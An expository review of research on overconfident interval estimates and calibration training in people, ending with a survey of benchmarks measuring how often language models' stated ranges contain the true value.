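In Soll and colleagues' first experiment, 594 people recruited online gave probabilities for facts about a randomly chosen US city, such as the income of a household picked at random. That income is uncertain both because incomes vary within the city and because the person answering doesn't know exactly how they are distributed. A calibrated answer has to allow for both, so it must be more spread out than the real incomes.

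The researchers measured how concentrated each person's probabilities were, on a scale from 0 (every range equally likely) to 1 (all the probability in one range). People averaged 0.44, close to the 0.40 of the real data. Given how often they put the probability in the wrong place, they would have needed to average 0.24 to be calibrated. They accounted fairly well for the variation in the world but not for their own ignorance of it, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

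The researchers gave some participants the true median for each city, which helped them put their probabilities in the right place. Participants who did not get the median should have spread their probabilities more widely to compensate, but the two groups' distributions were equally concentrated. In a second experiment, the researchers told some people the most common category for three questions and then openly stopped telling them. Their answers were still no more spread out than other people's.

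A third experiment, with 960 people, showed what was going wrong. For commuting time, for example, one group estimated the share of a city's workers in the most common category, whichever that was. The other group picked the category they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random worker would fall in it. Anyone who might have picked the wrong category should give a lower number for the second question than for the first. Suppose you think 42% of workers are in the most common category, and you are 70% sure you picked it. If you picked wrongly, perhaps 20% of workers are in your category. The chance that a random worker is in your category is then 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 35%.

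| | Average estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of falling in the category they picked | 41% | 28% |

People took some account of their doubts. Those who were "not at all confident" in their pick gave chances about 14 points lower than the corresponding estimates of the share, and were well calibrated. But those who were "extremely confident" gave chances about 15 points higher, which can't be right, since even complete certainty about the pick would only make the two numbers equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people average the two sources of uncertainty when they should add them. As a result, feeling well informed about a city seems to make people discount some of the real variation among its residents.

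This is the best-supported of the explanations so far, at least for quantities that vary across a population. It applies less clearly to a single fact, such as the year of the first balloon flight. All the uncertainty there comes from ignorance, so there is no other kind to average it with, yet people's ranges for such questions are among the narrowest.

### Whether a narrow range is a reasonable answer

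McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that one person values at $480,000 to $520,000 and another at $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, only the second range contains the price, but many buyers would still have preferred the first. Yaniv and Foster showed in the 1990s that people care about informativeness as well as accuracy, both when they give ranges and when they judge other people's.

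Some philosophers defend narrow ranges by arguing that, in ordinary conversation, a question about an uncertain quantity is a request for a useful guess, and a range that rules out very little isn't useful. On this view, people asked for a "90% interval" respond as if they had been asked for a useful guess. Their beliefs may be well calibrated, because they didn't mean the range as a report of what they were 90% sure of.

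The defence explains several results that would be puzzling if people were merely overconfident. People largely disregard the requested probability, so it makes little difference to the width of their intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen found that when people are asked how many of their own 90% intervals are right, they give a figure much lower than 90%. They do so because a lower count is no less informative than a higher one. People also give wider ranges when asked for each bound separately, because "50 million" is as definite an answer as "60 million" to a question about the lower bound, and they gain nothing by moving it inward.

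The obvious reply is that people are being asked to widen their ranges only when someone explicitly wants 90%, not in everyday conversation. McKenzie and colleagues' participants had read that about four of their 40 ranges should miss, and around 24 did. Defenders of the habit can answer that it may be sensible overall even if it gives wrong answers in an unusual setting, and that overriding it takes effort that people in a psychology experiment have little reason to make. That seems a fair defense of the habit, but defenders who make it are conceding that the particular answer was wrong.

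If people trade accuracy for informativeness on purpose, they should stop when honest answers pay better. Most interval experiments have not offered such a payment. A good test would pay people by the interval score and explain why honest answers earn more. The nearest evidence comes from Soll and colleagues, who paid for accurate probabilities with a version of the Brier score. They fixed the ranges in advance, so people could not narrow them to be more informative, and people were still overconfident. However, the bonus in the first experiment averaged only 55 cents, and participants never saw the scoring formula.

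Intervals were also too narrow when people gave each bound separately, even though that format should remove the incentive to be informative. The resulting 80% intervals contained the truth only 57% of the time. A preference for informative answers probably explains a good part of the narrowness, including most of the difference between formats. The rest looks like a real error in judging how wrong one might be.

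The defence also holds only if listeners know how to interpret a narrow range. The students who predicted other people's results knew how to interpret novices' ranges, but they took experts' ranges much too literally. The manufacturer's planners seem to have made the same mistake with their marketing staff.

McKenzie and colleagues, following Yaniv and Foster, suggest that people may keep giving narrow ranges because a listener can see at once whether a range is too wide to be useful, while the true value may become known only months later or never. People would have to write down dozens of ranges, wait for the answers and count to discover that their ranges contain the true value only half the time.

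## What feedback has done for people's intervals

Few people count how often their ranges contain the truth, so training experiments give them feedback. The experimenter collects a batch of answers, reveals the true values and may add a score. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (2004) distinguish several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is the true value alone, which leaves people to work out for themselves how often their ranges were right. Performance feedback is a measure of the forecaster's accuracy or bias, for instance that five of the last ten 90% ranges contained the truth.

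Training has a mixed record. Alpert and Raiffa achieved only a modest improvement, and Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list that study among those that found little sign of better calibration. Other experiments found clear gains, but people may have either learned to tell which of their estimates are shaky or become less sure of everything. The second would widen all their ranges, which improves coverage where the ranges were too narrow but makes them needlessly wide where they were already wide enough.

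### Half an hour with money at stake

Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, tested 87 people in Paris, most of them students. Of these, 53 went through a half-hour training session with 20 questions. For each question, the experimenters supplied a reference range that was certain to contain the answer, and participants chose an interval inside it. They started with 2,000 points, worth €20. They lost 100 points if their interval missed the answer, and otherwise lost points in proportion to its width, so they lost 25 for an interval a quarter as wide as the reference range. After each question, participants saw everyone's intervals and losses, and a ranking of the players.

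The trained group and 34 untrained people then answered ten new questions, giving 10%, 50% and 90% intervals without any feedback.

| Nominal level | Coverage, untrained | Coverage, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 90% | 48% | 53% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The trained group also had slightly higher coverage at every level, including the 10% level, where the intervals were already too wide. One would expect this if the training had made people a little more cautious in general.

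Dargnies and Hollard report that the training worked for men, whose median coverage at the 90% level rose by one question in ten, while women's barely changed. The evidence is weak, since the result for men has a p-value of 0.089 and comes from splitting an already small sample. They also read a regression as showing a benefit on almost every question, but its coefficients measure how the effect of training on each question differs from its effect on the first, where the trained group did worse than the untrained one.

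The payments may be part of the reason for the small effect. If w is the interval's width as a share of the reference range, the expected payment is

−100 + 100 × (probability of a hit) × (1 − w)

The game's scoring favours lower coverage on harder questions, as does a reward of one point per hit with a small deduction for width. If a person's belief follows a bell curve, the highest-scoring interval has about 95% coverage when the standard deviation is one-twentieth of the reference range, and about 70% when it is a fifth. Mastering the game would therefore teach someone nothing about what a 90% interval means. Dargnies and Hollard believed that no payment scheme could reward honest intervals, although Winkler's interval score, which does, had been available since 1972.

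### Learning how noisy a series is

Past values give people more information for forecasting a time series, such as monthly sales, than they have when answering a trivia question. These values show how much the series fluctuates, and intervals should be wider when it fluctuates more. People underuse this information. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 business students 18 series with three levels of randomness. Compared with intervals from a simple regression, the students' intervals responded strongly to trends but too little to randomness.

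In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), participants gave ranges meant to contain the true values with a given probability, received feedback, and then gave ranges for new series. They could also change the probability attached to their ranges. Their forecasts were overconfident at first and improved significantly after the feedback.

Forecasters could improve coverage by widening every range. Suppose random variation has a standard deviation of 10 in one series and 30 in another, and a forecaster sees the trend correctly but gives equally wide ranges for both.

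| Ranges labelled 90% | Coverage, calm series | Coverage, noisy series | Average coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±25 for both | 99% | 60% | 79% | 50 |
| ±40 for both | over 99% | 82% | 91% | 80 |
| ±16 for the calm series, ±49 for the noisy one | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66 |

Widening both ranges gives nearly the same average coverage as matching them to the noise. A researcher has to look at how width varies with the noise in the series to distinguish the two.

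Bolger and Önkal-Atay concluded that their participants improved chiefly by learning to judge how much noise each series contained, not simply by moving to extremely wide ranges and very high probabilities. Among the experiments on people, this is the best evidence that feedback can make intervals more informative about uncertainty as well as wider. But they set out to show what feedback could do under favourable conditions. Participants already had the information they needed in front of them, and feedback taught them to use it. Someone guessing the population of Spain has no plotted history to show the likely error, only a sense of how much they know about it.

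### When everyone becomes less sure

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six tests, with 100 interval questions and 100 two-choice questions in all. After each test, analysts saw the correct answers and how their results compared with a calibrated person's. They also learned techniques for setting a range:

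- **Starting wide.** The course told analysts to begin with extremely wide ranges and narrow them.
- **The equivalent bet.** Analysts imagined winning $1,000 if the true value fell on the right side of a bound, or spinning a wheel with a 95% chance of the same prize. If they preferred the wheel, they were less than 95% sure, and moved the bound outward.
- **The premortem.** Analysts assumed that their answer was wrong, thought of reasons why, and adjusted it.

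The analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities about a week before the course, and did so again after it, usually within a few days. They also judged 20 statements about which of two cities was larger and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The approximate figures below follow from Kelly and Mandel's averages and test statistics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
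| Coverage of 90% intervals | about 38% | about 74% |
| Accuracy on two-choice questions | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence on two-choice questions | about 70% | about 62% |

The gain in coverage was far larger than in the Paris experiment. It also carried over from the assorted general-knowledge questions in the course to a test about cities. There was no untrained group, but practice alone is unlikely to have produced such a large change within two weeks.

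Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training mainly made the analysts less confident, which helped on the questions where they had been too sure and hurt on the others. On the two-choice questions, the analysts began about ten points underconfident, so getting better at judging their own uncertainty should have made them more confident. Instead, their confidence fell, leaving them about 14 points underconfident. The course may have encouraged the drop in confidence, because it repeatedly warned trainees that they would probably be overconfident, and its scale had two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence.

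Kelly and Mandel add that analysts who improved more on intervals did not improve more on two-choice questions, as they might have if both changes came from a single improved skill. This is weak evidence against a single skill, because a correlation would have been hard to detect even if there were one. With 20 two-choice questions before the course and 20 after, luck alone would make an individual's change in score vary by about 13 percentage points, roughly as much as the analysts' changes actually varied.

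After the course, the analysts still made their ranges slightly narrower for cities they knew better, and those ranges contained the truth slightly less often. So the training had not taught them how much to narrow their ranges for familiar cities.

Losing confidence could also do harm at work. Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in an earlier study of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts. If an organisation sent such forecasters on the course to improve their intervals, their ordinary probability judgements might get worse.

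### Feedback on oneself and lessons on the subject

Another way to help forecasters is to teach them about the subject. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this with performance feedback. Their experiment used probabilities, not intervals. They showed 84 undergraduates 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Half the slides had proved hard for an earlier group, and half had proved easy.

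One group then got a graph of its members' calibration and a few minutes of individual advice, which stressed avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The confidence figures below are the average probability people gave to the period they thought more likely.

| Training | Slides | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
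|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 56%, 58% | 75%, 69% |
| | Easy | 73%, 75% | 77%, 72% |
| Art history lecture | Hard | 57%, 71% | 75%, 90% |
| | Easy | 74%, 81% | 78%, 92% |
| None | Hard | 58%, 60% | 77%, 77% |
| | Easy | 75%, 79% | 80%, 82% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 points to 11. It did not improve discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to things that turn out true and things that turn out false. The lecture improved discrimination, most clearly on the hard slides, but it also raised confidence by about 15 points on both kinds of slide. Accuracy rose almost as much on the hard slides, so overconfidence barely changed there, but accuracy rose by only 7 points on the easy slides, where overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11.

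Knowing more about art raised the students' confidence by about the same amount whether or not it had helped them much. Expertise similarly made intervals narrower without much improving coverage, so teaching people about a subject can make their forecasts more useful without making their confidence better calibrated.

The effect of the performance feedback looks much like the general loss of confidence among the intelligence analysts. Before the feedback, the students were only about 2 points more confident on easy slides than on hard ones, although they were 16 points more accurate on the easy ones. Afterward, the difference in confidence was about 3.5 points. The students had become less confident on both kinds of slides, and slightly underconfident on the easy ones, but had learned little about which slides they should be less sure of.

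### How far the gains spread and how long they last

The most intensive of these studies, *Training for calibration* (1980), also concerns probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. According to Stone and Opel, this included calibration graphs, several scores and a discussion of 5 to 10 minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A three-session version produced the same pattern.

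Such quick learning suggests that people picked up something simple. If they had been learning to recognise many kinds of shaky knowledge, the later sessions should have helped more.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested some of the same people again for *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). Ten had finished three training sessions three to six months earlier, and six had finished 11 sessions a year earlier. The new test had 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities had more people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted the questions into easy and hard by how far apart the two numbers being compared were. They compared the trained people with untrained recruits and with eight psychologists and research assistants, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence.

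They also measured sensitivity, which is how well each person's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions. If someone is right on 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, their average confidence should also be 20 points higher on the easy ones. A difference of 10 points would give a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Group | Accuracy | Average confidence | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
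| Untrained | 68% | 74% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Experts on overconfidence | 75% | 68% | 0.60 |

Months later, the trained group was still less confident than the untrained group and had the best calibration score of the three groups. When trained people said they were certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for untrained people. So at least part of the effect seems to last, although the groups were not randomly assigned. But trained people were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people.

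Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained group was really better calibrated. They estimated that trained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% of the answers right, and untrained people on one where they got 78% right. The trained group scored 67%, which was close to that 63% and to its score in the last round of training. On an easier test, the untrained group might have been better calibrated. The training may have changed the level of difficulty at which people happened to be calibrated.

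The experts were all underconfident because they had heard so much about overconfidence. They were also the only group with noticeably better sensitivity, though they adjusted their confidence by only 60% of the right amount. It is hard to know whether studying calibration gave them this advantage, because they also knew more of the answers.

The same insensitivity persisted despite feedback in a more recent experiment on forecasts. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country. Participants predicted the next year's figure and gave the probability that their prediction was within 20% of the truth, in effect putting a probability on a range of fixed width. One group saw the true figure after each of its first ten forecasts but not after the next ten, while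 the other group never saw it.

The feedback group was overconfident by 24 points in both sessions. The other group's overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38, apparently because people assumed that practice was making them better. Feedback thus prevented overconfidence from growing, even in the second session, when people were no longer shown the true figures. But the relationship between difficulty and overconfidence was equally strong in both groups. A second experiment varied how often people got feedback, and more frequent feedback was no more effective.

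Feedback also made people's forecasts more erratic. It roughly halved their tendency to predict too much inflation, but their average error stayed the same. Niu and Harvey suggest that people saw how unpredictable the outcomes were and tried to imitate that in their forecasts. They should have kept their forecasts steady and lowered their stated confidence.

Niu and Harvey conclude from earlier experiments that outcome feedback reduces misplaced confidence when all the questions are about the same sort of thing, and generally fails when they are unrelated. In one experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common. Their overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of questions and did not return when feedback stopped. In other experiments, outcome feedback on miscellaneous general-knowledge questions had no effect, except in one that had only ten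 people in each group.

The intelligence analysts' course also used miscellaneous questions, yet coverage rose sharply, probably because the course gave the analysts their scores and told them what to do about a low one. People who see only a series of unrelated true values have to work out the size of their error themselves.

### Forecasters who learn the answers at work

For more than a decade, a regular survey has asked chief financial officers (CFOs) in the United States for 80% intervals for the stock market's return over the next year. The return is public, so they can easily check their forecasts. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,800 of these forecasts. The intervals contained the actual return 31.5% of the time. They were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while the historical spread of returns implies a width of about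 40.6.

After a miss, CFOs widened their next interval by almost 15% on average, and those who had missed on the low side moved the lower part of the range more. But the widening added only about two percentage points to intervals that started out 12.3 points wide. At that rate, it would take about 14 misses to reach the historical width. The response also weakened with experience, from 3.0 points after the first miss to no measurable widening after the ninth.

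Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people update their beliefs rationally but begin too sure of themselves. A surprising return raises a CFO's estimate of market volatility, but only slightly if the CFO holds that estimate firmly, and each further year of experience makes it firmer. This fits the finding that the worst-calibrated quarter of CFOs widened their intervals by only 3.2% after a miss, while the best-calibrated quarter widened theirs by 23.7%.

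Market returns are also hard to learn from. Each forecast takes a year to resolve, and an unusual year makes almost everybody miss at once. None of the 280 CFOs who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave an interval that contained the following year's return of −47.2%.

Weather forecasters, who can check a forecast the next day and then make another, are the standard example of good calibration. Kelly and Mandel mention racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as others who get prompt feedback and are well calibrated. Most of the evidence on weather forecasters concerns probabilities rather than intervals. In US Weather Bureau records from 1967 and 1968, the stated chance of rain in the period just ahead differed from the observed frequency by about three percentage points on average. The exception is Murphy and Winkler's small Denver experiment, where experienced forecasters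 did well with intervals but not when they assigned probabilities to ranges of fixed width.

Feedback may help weather forecasters give good intervals, but so may having good data and making similar predictions every day. Without a comparable group that never learns the outcomes, it is unclear how much each contributes.

A large forecasting tournament tested training in a randomised experiment, again with probabilities. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made almost 500,000 forecasts about world events, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that forecasters were on average 65.4% sure of their favoured outcomes and were right 63.3% of the time. The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to take an hour of training or none.

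| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training more than halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect lasted through a forecasting year of about nine months. The training included a practice test with feedback, but it also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to feedback alone. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, and the rest from slightly better accuracy.

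Years of further feedback seem to have added little. All forecasters could see their scores on a leaderboard that the organisers updated whenever a question closed, but people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. They had little room to improve, because average confidence was already within two points of accuracy in the first month, before most of the feedback could have arrived. Moore and colleagues had designed the tournament to encourage good calibration from the start, for example by making forecasters assign a probability to every possible outcome. Most of the remaining error was at the extreme, where events that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time.

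## How often language models' intervals contain the truth

Language models with no special training in stating ranges are overprecise too. In tests published since 2025, their ranges at nominal levels of 90% to 99% contained the true value about 6% to 80% of the time. Much of the variation comes from the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73% coverage on one set of questions at a nominal level of 90%, but only 43% on another at a nominal level of 95%.

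### Forecasts about the news

QuantSightBench, the test by Qin and Andriushchenko, has 1,000 questions like the one about the silver deficit. An automated pipeline drew them from news articles, and their answers were due between September 2025 and January 2026. Qin and Andriushchenko chose models whose documented knowledge ended before September 2025 so that the models wouldn't already know the answers. In the main version of the test, a model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval. The prompt included an instruction to use wide intervals if the model found nothing relevant.

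| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the intervals from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 models, missed the true value at twice the intended rate, and those from DeepSeek v3.2 missed it at nearly four times the intended rate. Chance can shift each figure by two or three points, so the order of Grok 4, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 means little, but chance can't explain a shortfall of 11 points.

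Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on the logarithmic interval score despite its moderate coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that its intervals were wide and still missed. A more likely cause is that some intervals missed the true value by a lot, because the score penalizes missing by a factor of two as much as making the upper bound a million times the lower one.

Some of the questions don't seem to be true forecasts. Of the three examples in the paper, only the silver question clearly asks about something still unknown in August 2025. Another asks how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide annually by 2035, but governments had already settled on $300 billion at a UN summit in November 2024. The third asks how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 from the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171. Articles from that summer would have given the toll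 or something close to it. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall, and three examples are too few to tell how many got through. Any that did probably raised coverage, so coverage on real forecasts may be lower than the table shows.

### Large numbers and hard questions

The models' intervals contained the true value less often when that value was larger. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' did so less than half the time. The students studied by McKenzie and colleagues also gave ranges that were too narrow for very large numbers.

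Part of this drop may come from sorting the questions by their outcomes. A number that turns out surprisingly high is more likely both to land in a higher group and to exceed the upper bound, so even a calibrated forecaster would have somewhat lower coverage in the top group. But the groups are broad, each spanning at least a factor of ten over most of the scale, so this probably explains only a small part of the drop.

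Coverage also fell as models did more rounds of searching, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Models search longer when a question is hard, and they evidently did not widen their ranges enough to compensate, so the extra searching itself probably did not lower coverage.

Some evidence suggests that models widen their intervals a little when they are less sure. For each model, Qin and Andriushchenko compared the width of the intervals with the error of their midpoints, dividing both by the true value. Width rose with error for every model, but this can happen even when a model is equally sure of everything. Suppose a model always answers with its best guess plus or minus 20%, and the true value is 100. If the guess is 100, the interval is 40 wide and the error is zero. If the guess is 1,000, the interval is 400 wide and the error is 900. The worse guess has the wider interval,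 although the margin is 20% in both cases. Low guesses have the opposite effect, but a positive guess can't be too low by more than 100% of the true value, so the largest errors all come from high guesses.

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, avoided this problem by dividing each interval's width by the larger of its bounds. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on numerical questions drawn from company finances, medical exams and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. By this measure, the intervals were widest for finance, where the models did worst, and narrowest for MMLU, where they did best. This suggests that the models give wider intervals when questions are harder, though different kinds of quantity might also call for different widths. Either way, the intervals did not widen nearly enough. GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals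 contained the answer 68% of the time on MMLU, 60% on medicine and 19% on finance. The finance figure may be unfairly low, because the prompts apparently included the question without the company report it was based on.

### Larger models, more reasoning and web search

Many recent models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the amount in a version of their test that gave models some background on each question but no search tool.

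| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

More reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.5, but the other changes are small enough that they may be mostly chance.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort made the intervals somewhat wider, but across all the reasoning models it did not measurably improve coverage. Model size mattered more, with 43% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

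The wording of the questions may partly explain why these results are much worse than those on QuantSightBench. In one example, Hobor and colleagues ask for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In reports of surveys, that phrase usually refers to the error from sampling a limited number of people, which can be a percentage point or less in a large survey. An interval based on this meaning would leave out the model's own uncertainty about the percentage, which is a far larger source of error.

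Access to information has mixed effects. Qin and Andriushchenko found that a search tool helped weaker models most, especially GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, coverage was slightly lower with search than with background information alone, at every level of effort. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search made some models less accurate, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest the search results interfered with what the models already knew. Forecasters should narrow their ranges in response to new information only if it also brings those ranges closer to the truth, and an article on a related figure may not do that.

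*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on numerical questions automatically generated each day from fresh news, with answers due the next day. Answers to these questions are less likely to have leaked than answers to questions about the past. The main comparison uses a relative weighted interval score (lower is better), which doesn't show how often the intervals contained the truth. With ReAct, a simple program for running agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.92 and Qwen3.8-Max 0.91, compared with 1.11 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests some progress, but the choice of program could matter more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.15 with another program, MiroFlow, perhaps because of a few enormous misses.

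### Asking for a higher level

In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges when asked for 95% than when asked for 80%, as they should, but the ranges didn't widen enough. Coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. Stating a level in the prompt also helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt asked for a range without a level and 75% when it specified 90%.

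Older and smaller models have responded much less. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10¹³. Epstein and colleagues mainly tested small, cheap models of the time, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions. The models gave their bounds as whole powers of ten, and on average their 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

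The restriction to whole powers of ten can't explain the shortfall. It would make a calibrated forecaster's intervals slightly too wide, because the bounds have to contain at least the requested probability. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals had 63% coverage at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Bahaj and colleagues tested lower levels as well. The table gives GPT-4o mini's coverage when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

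| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| MMLU | 69% | 68% | 67% |

With step-by-step reasoning, coverage on MMLU rose to about 80% at every confidence level. The intervals were therefore too wide at the 60% level and too narrow at the 95% level.

Bahaj and colleagues emphasise that the length of the intervals had almost no correlation with the requested level. That is weaker evidence than the flat coverage. The true answers ran from single digits to almost ten trillion, so a few very large intervals would dominate any correlation based on length. The correlation could be close to zero even if a model widened every interval correctly.

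They also showed GPT-4o mini three of its own earlier ranges for a question, without the true value, and asked it to propose a better one. Coverage fell, from 60% to 51% on the medical questions.

### Whether models use only part of a distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the flat coverage. They suppose that a model could in principle infer a whole distribution for the answer, but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice is randomly positioned and holds a fixed share, β, of the probability. The model then gives the correct quantiles of the slice, as if the slice were the whole distribution.

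A 90% interval would then contain 90% of the slice, or 0.9 × β of the whole distribution, where β is the slice's share of the whole. If the whole distribution is calibrated, the interval would contain the true answer with probability 0.9 × β. With β at 65%, the predictions roughly match GPT-4o mini's results on FermiEval.

| Requested level | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
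| 50% | 33% | not tested |
| 80% | 52% | not tested |
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

Under the slice hypothesis, coverage can never exceed β, so it levels off as the requested level approaches 100%. A model that always gave the same range, whatever level was requested, would also have flat coverage. The two explanations differ only at lower requested levels, where the slice hypothesis predicts that coverage falls steeply.

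Bahaj and colleagues' results for the same model are the closest thing to a test of the hypothesis, and they fit it badly. Under the hypothesis, if GPT-4o mini covers 60% of medical answers at the 95% level, it should cover only 38% at the 60% level. It still covered 60%. The test is imperfect because some of these answers are facts that the model may have remembered. If it is certain that a vaccine takes three doses, every slice of its distribution contains only the number three, and coverage doesn't depend on the level. Memory is less likely to explain the results on the finance questions, which the model mostly got wrong. Coverage there should have fallen from 21% to 13%, but it fell only to 17%.

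If the slice moves at random, asking the same question many times should also produce ranges in different places. With β at 65%, the lower bound of a 90% interval could fall anywhere from the 3rd to the 38th percentile of the whole distribution, and exactly 5% of these lower bounds would lie below the true 5% quantile. A researcher could recover that quantile by collecting many lower bounds and taking the value that 5% of them fall below, then do the same for the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works if the hypothesis is true, but they did not try it on a model.

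Bahaj and colleagues similarly combined three of GPT-4o mini's ranges into one, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. The positions of three randomly placed slices should span, on average, half the space they can move in, so coverage should rise by (1 − β)/2. The table uses the 90% ranges and takes β from the coverage of single ranges.

| Questions | Single range | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, observed |
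|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 19% | 58% | 35% |
| Medical exams | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| MMLU | 68% | 80% | 76% |

The ranges vary from one answer to the next, but by less than the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis could still be true if the model's whole distribution is also wrong, particularly for the finance questions. But then recovering the whole distribution would not give calibrated intervals either.

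A better test would ask FermiEval's questions many times at confidence levels from 20% to 99%, then check whether coverage rises in proportion to the level and whether pooled bounds reach the requested coverage. If the hypothesis is right, pooling repeated answers could be used in practice to fix the intervals without any feedback. But if models ignore the level, there is no particular reason to expect pooled answers to reach 90% coverage when the prompt asks for 90%.

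### Stating a whole distribution

A researcher can also ask a model to give its whole distribution instead of bounds. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, did this for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. They calculated many of the statistics for unusual groups because a model was unlikely to have seen those figures in training. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The model chose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and gave its parameters.

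The models' distributions were too narrow for company finance and health but too wide for jobs, a rare case of underconfidence about quantities. For a bell curve, 80% of true values should fall within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. In company finance, even the best models had to go out to about three standard deviations to include 80%, so their distributions should have been more than twice as wide. The models also tended to overestimate, so more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions.

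Renda and colleagues compared the models with a simple alternative, a distribution built from five records drawn at random from the relevant group, and scored both with the CRPS. The reasoning model o4-mini did about as well as the five records on company finance, slightly worse on health and more than twice as badly on jobs. A model's stated uncertainty was a useful guide to its errors on the health questions but not reliably on the others. So someone who used the width of a distribution to decide which estimates to check would often check the wrong ones.

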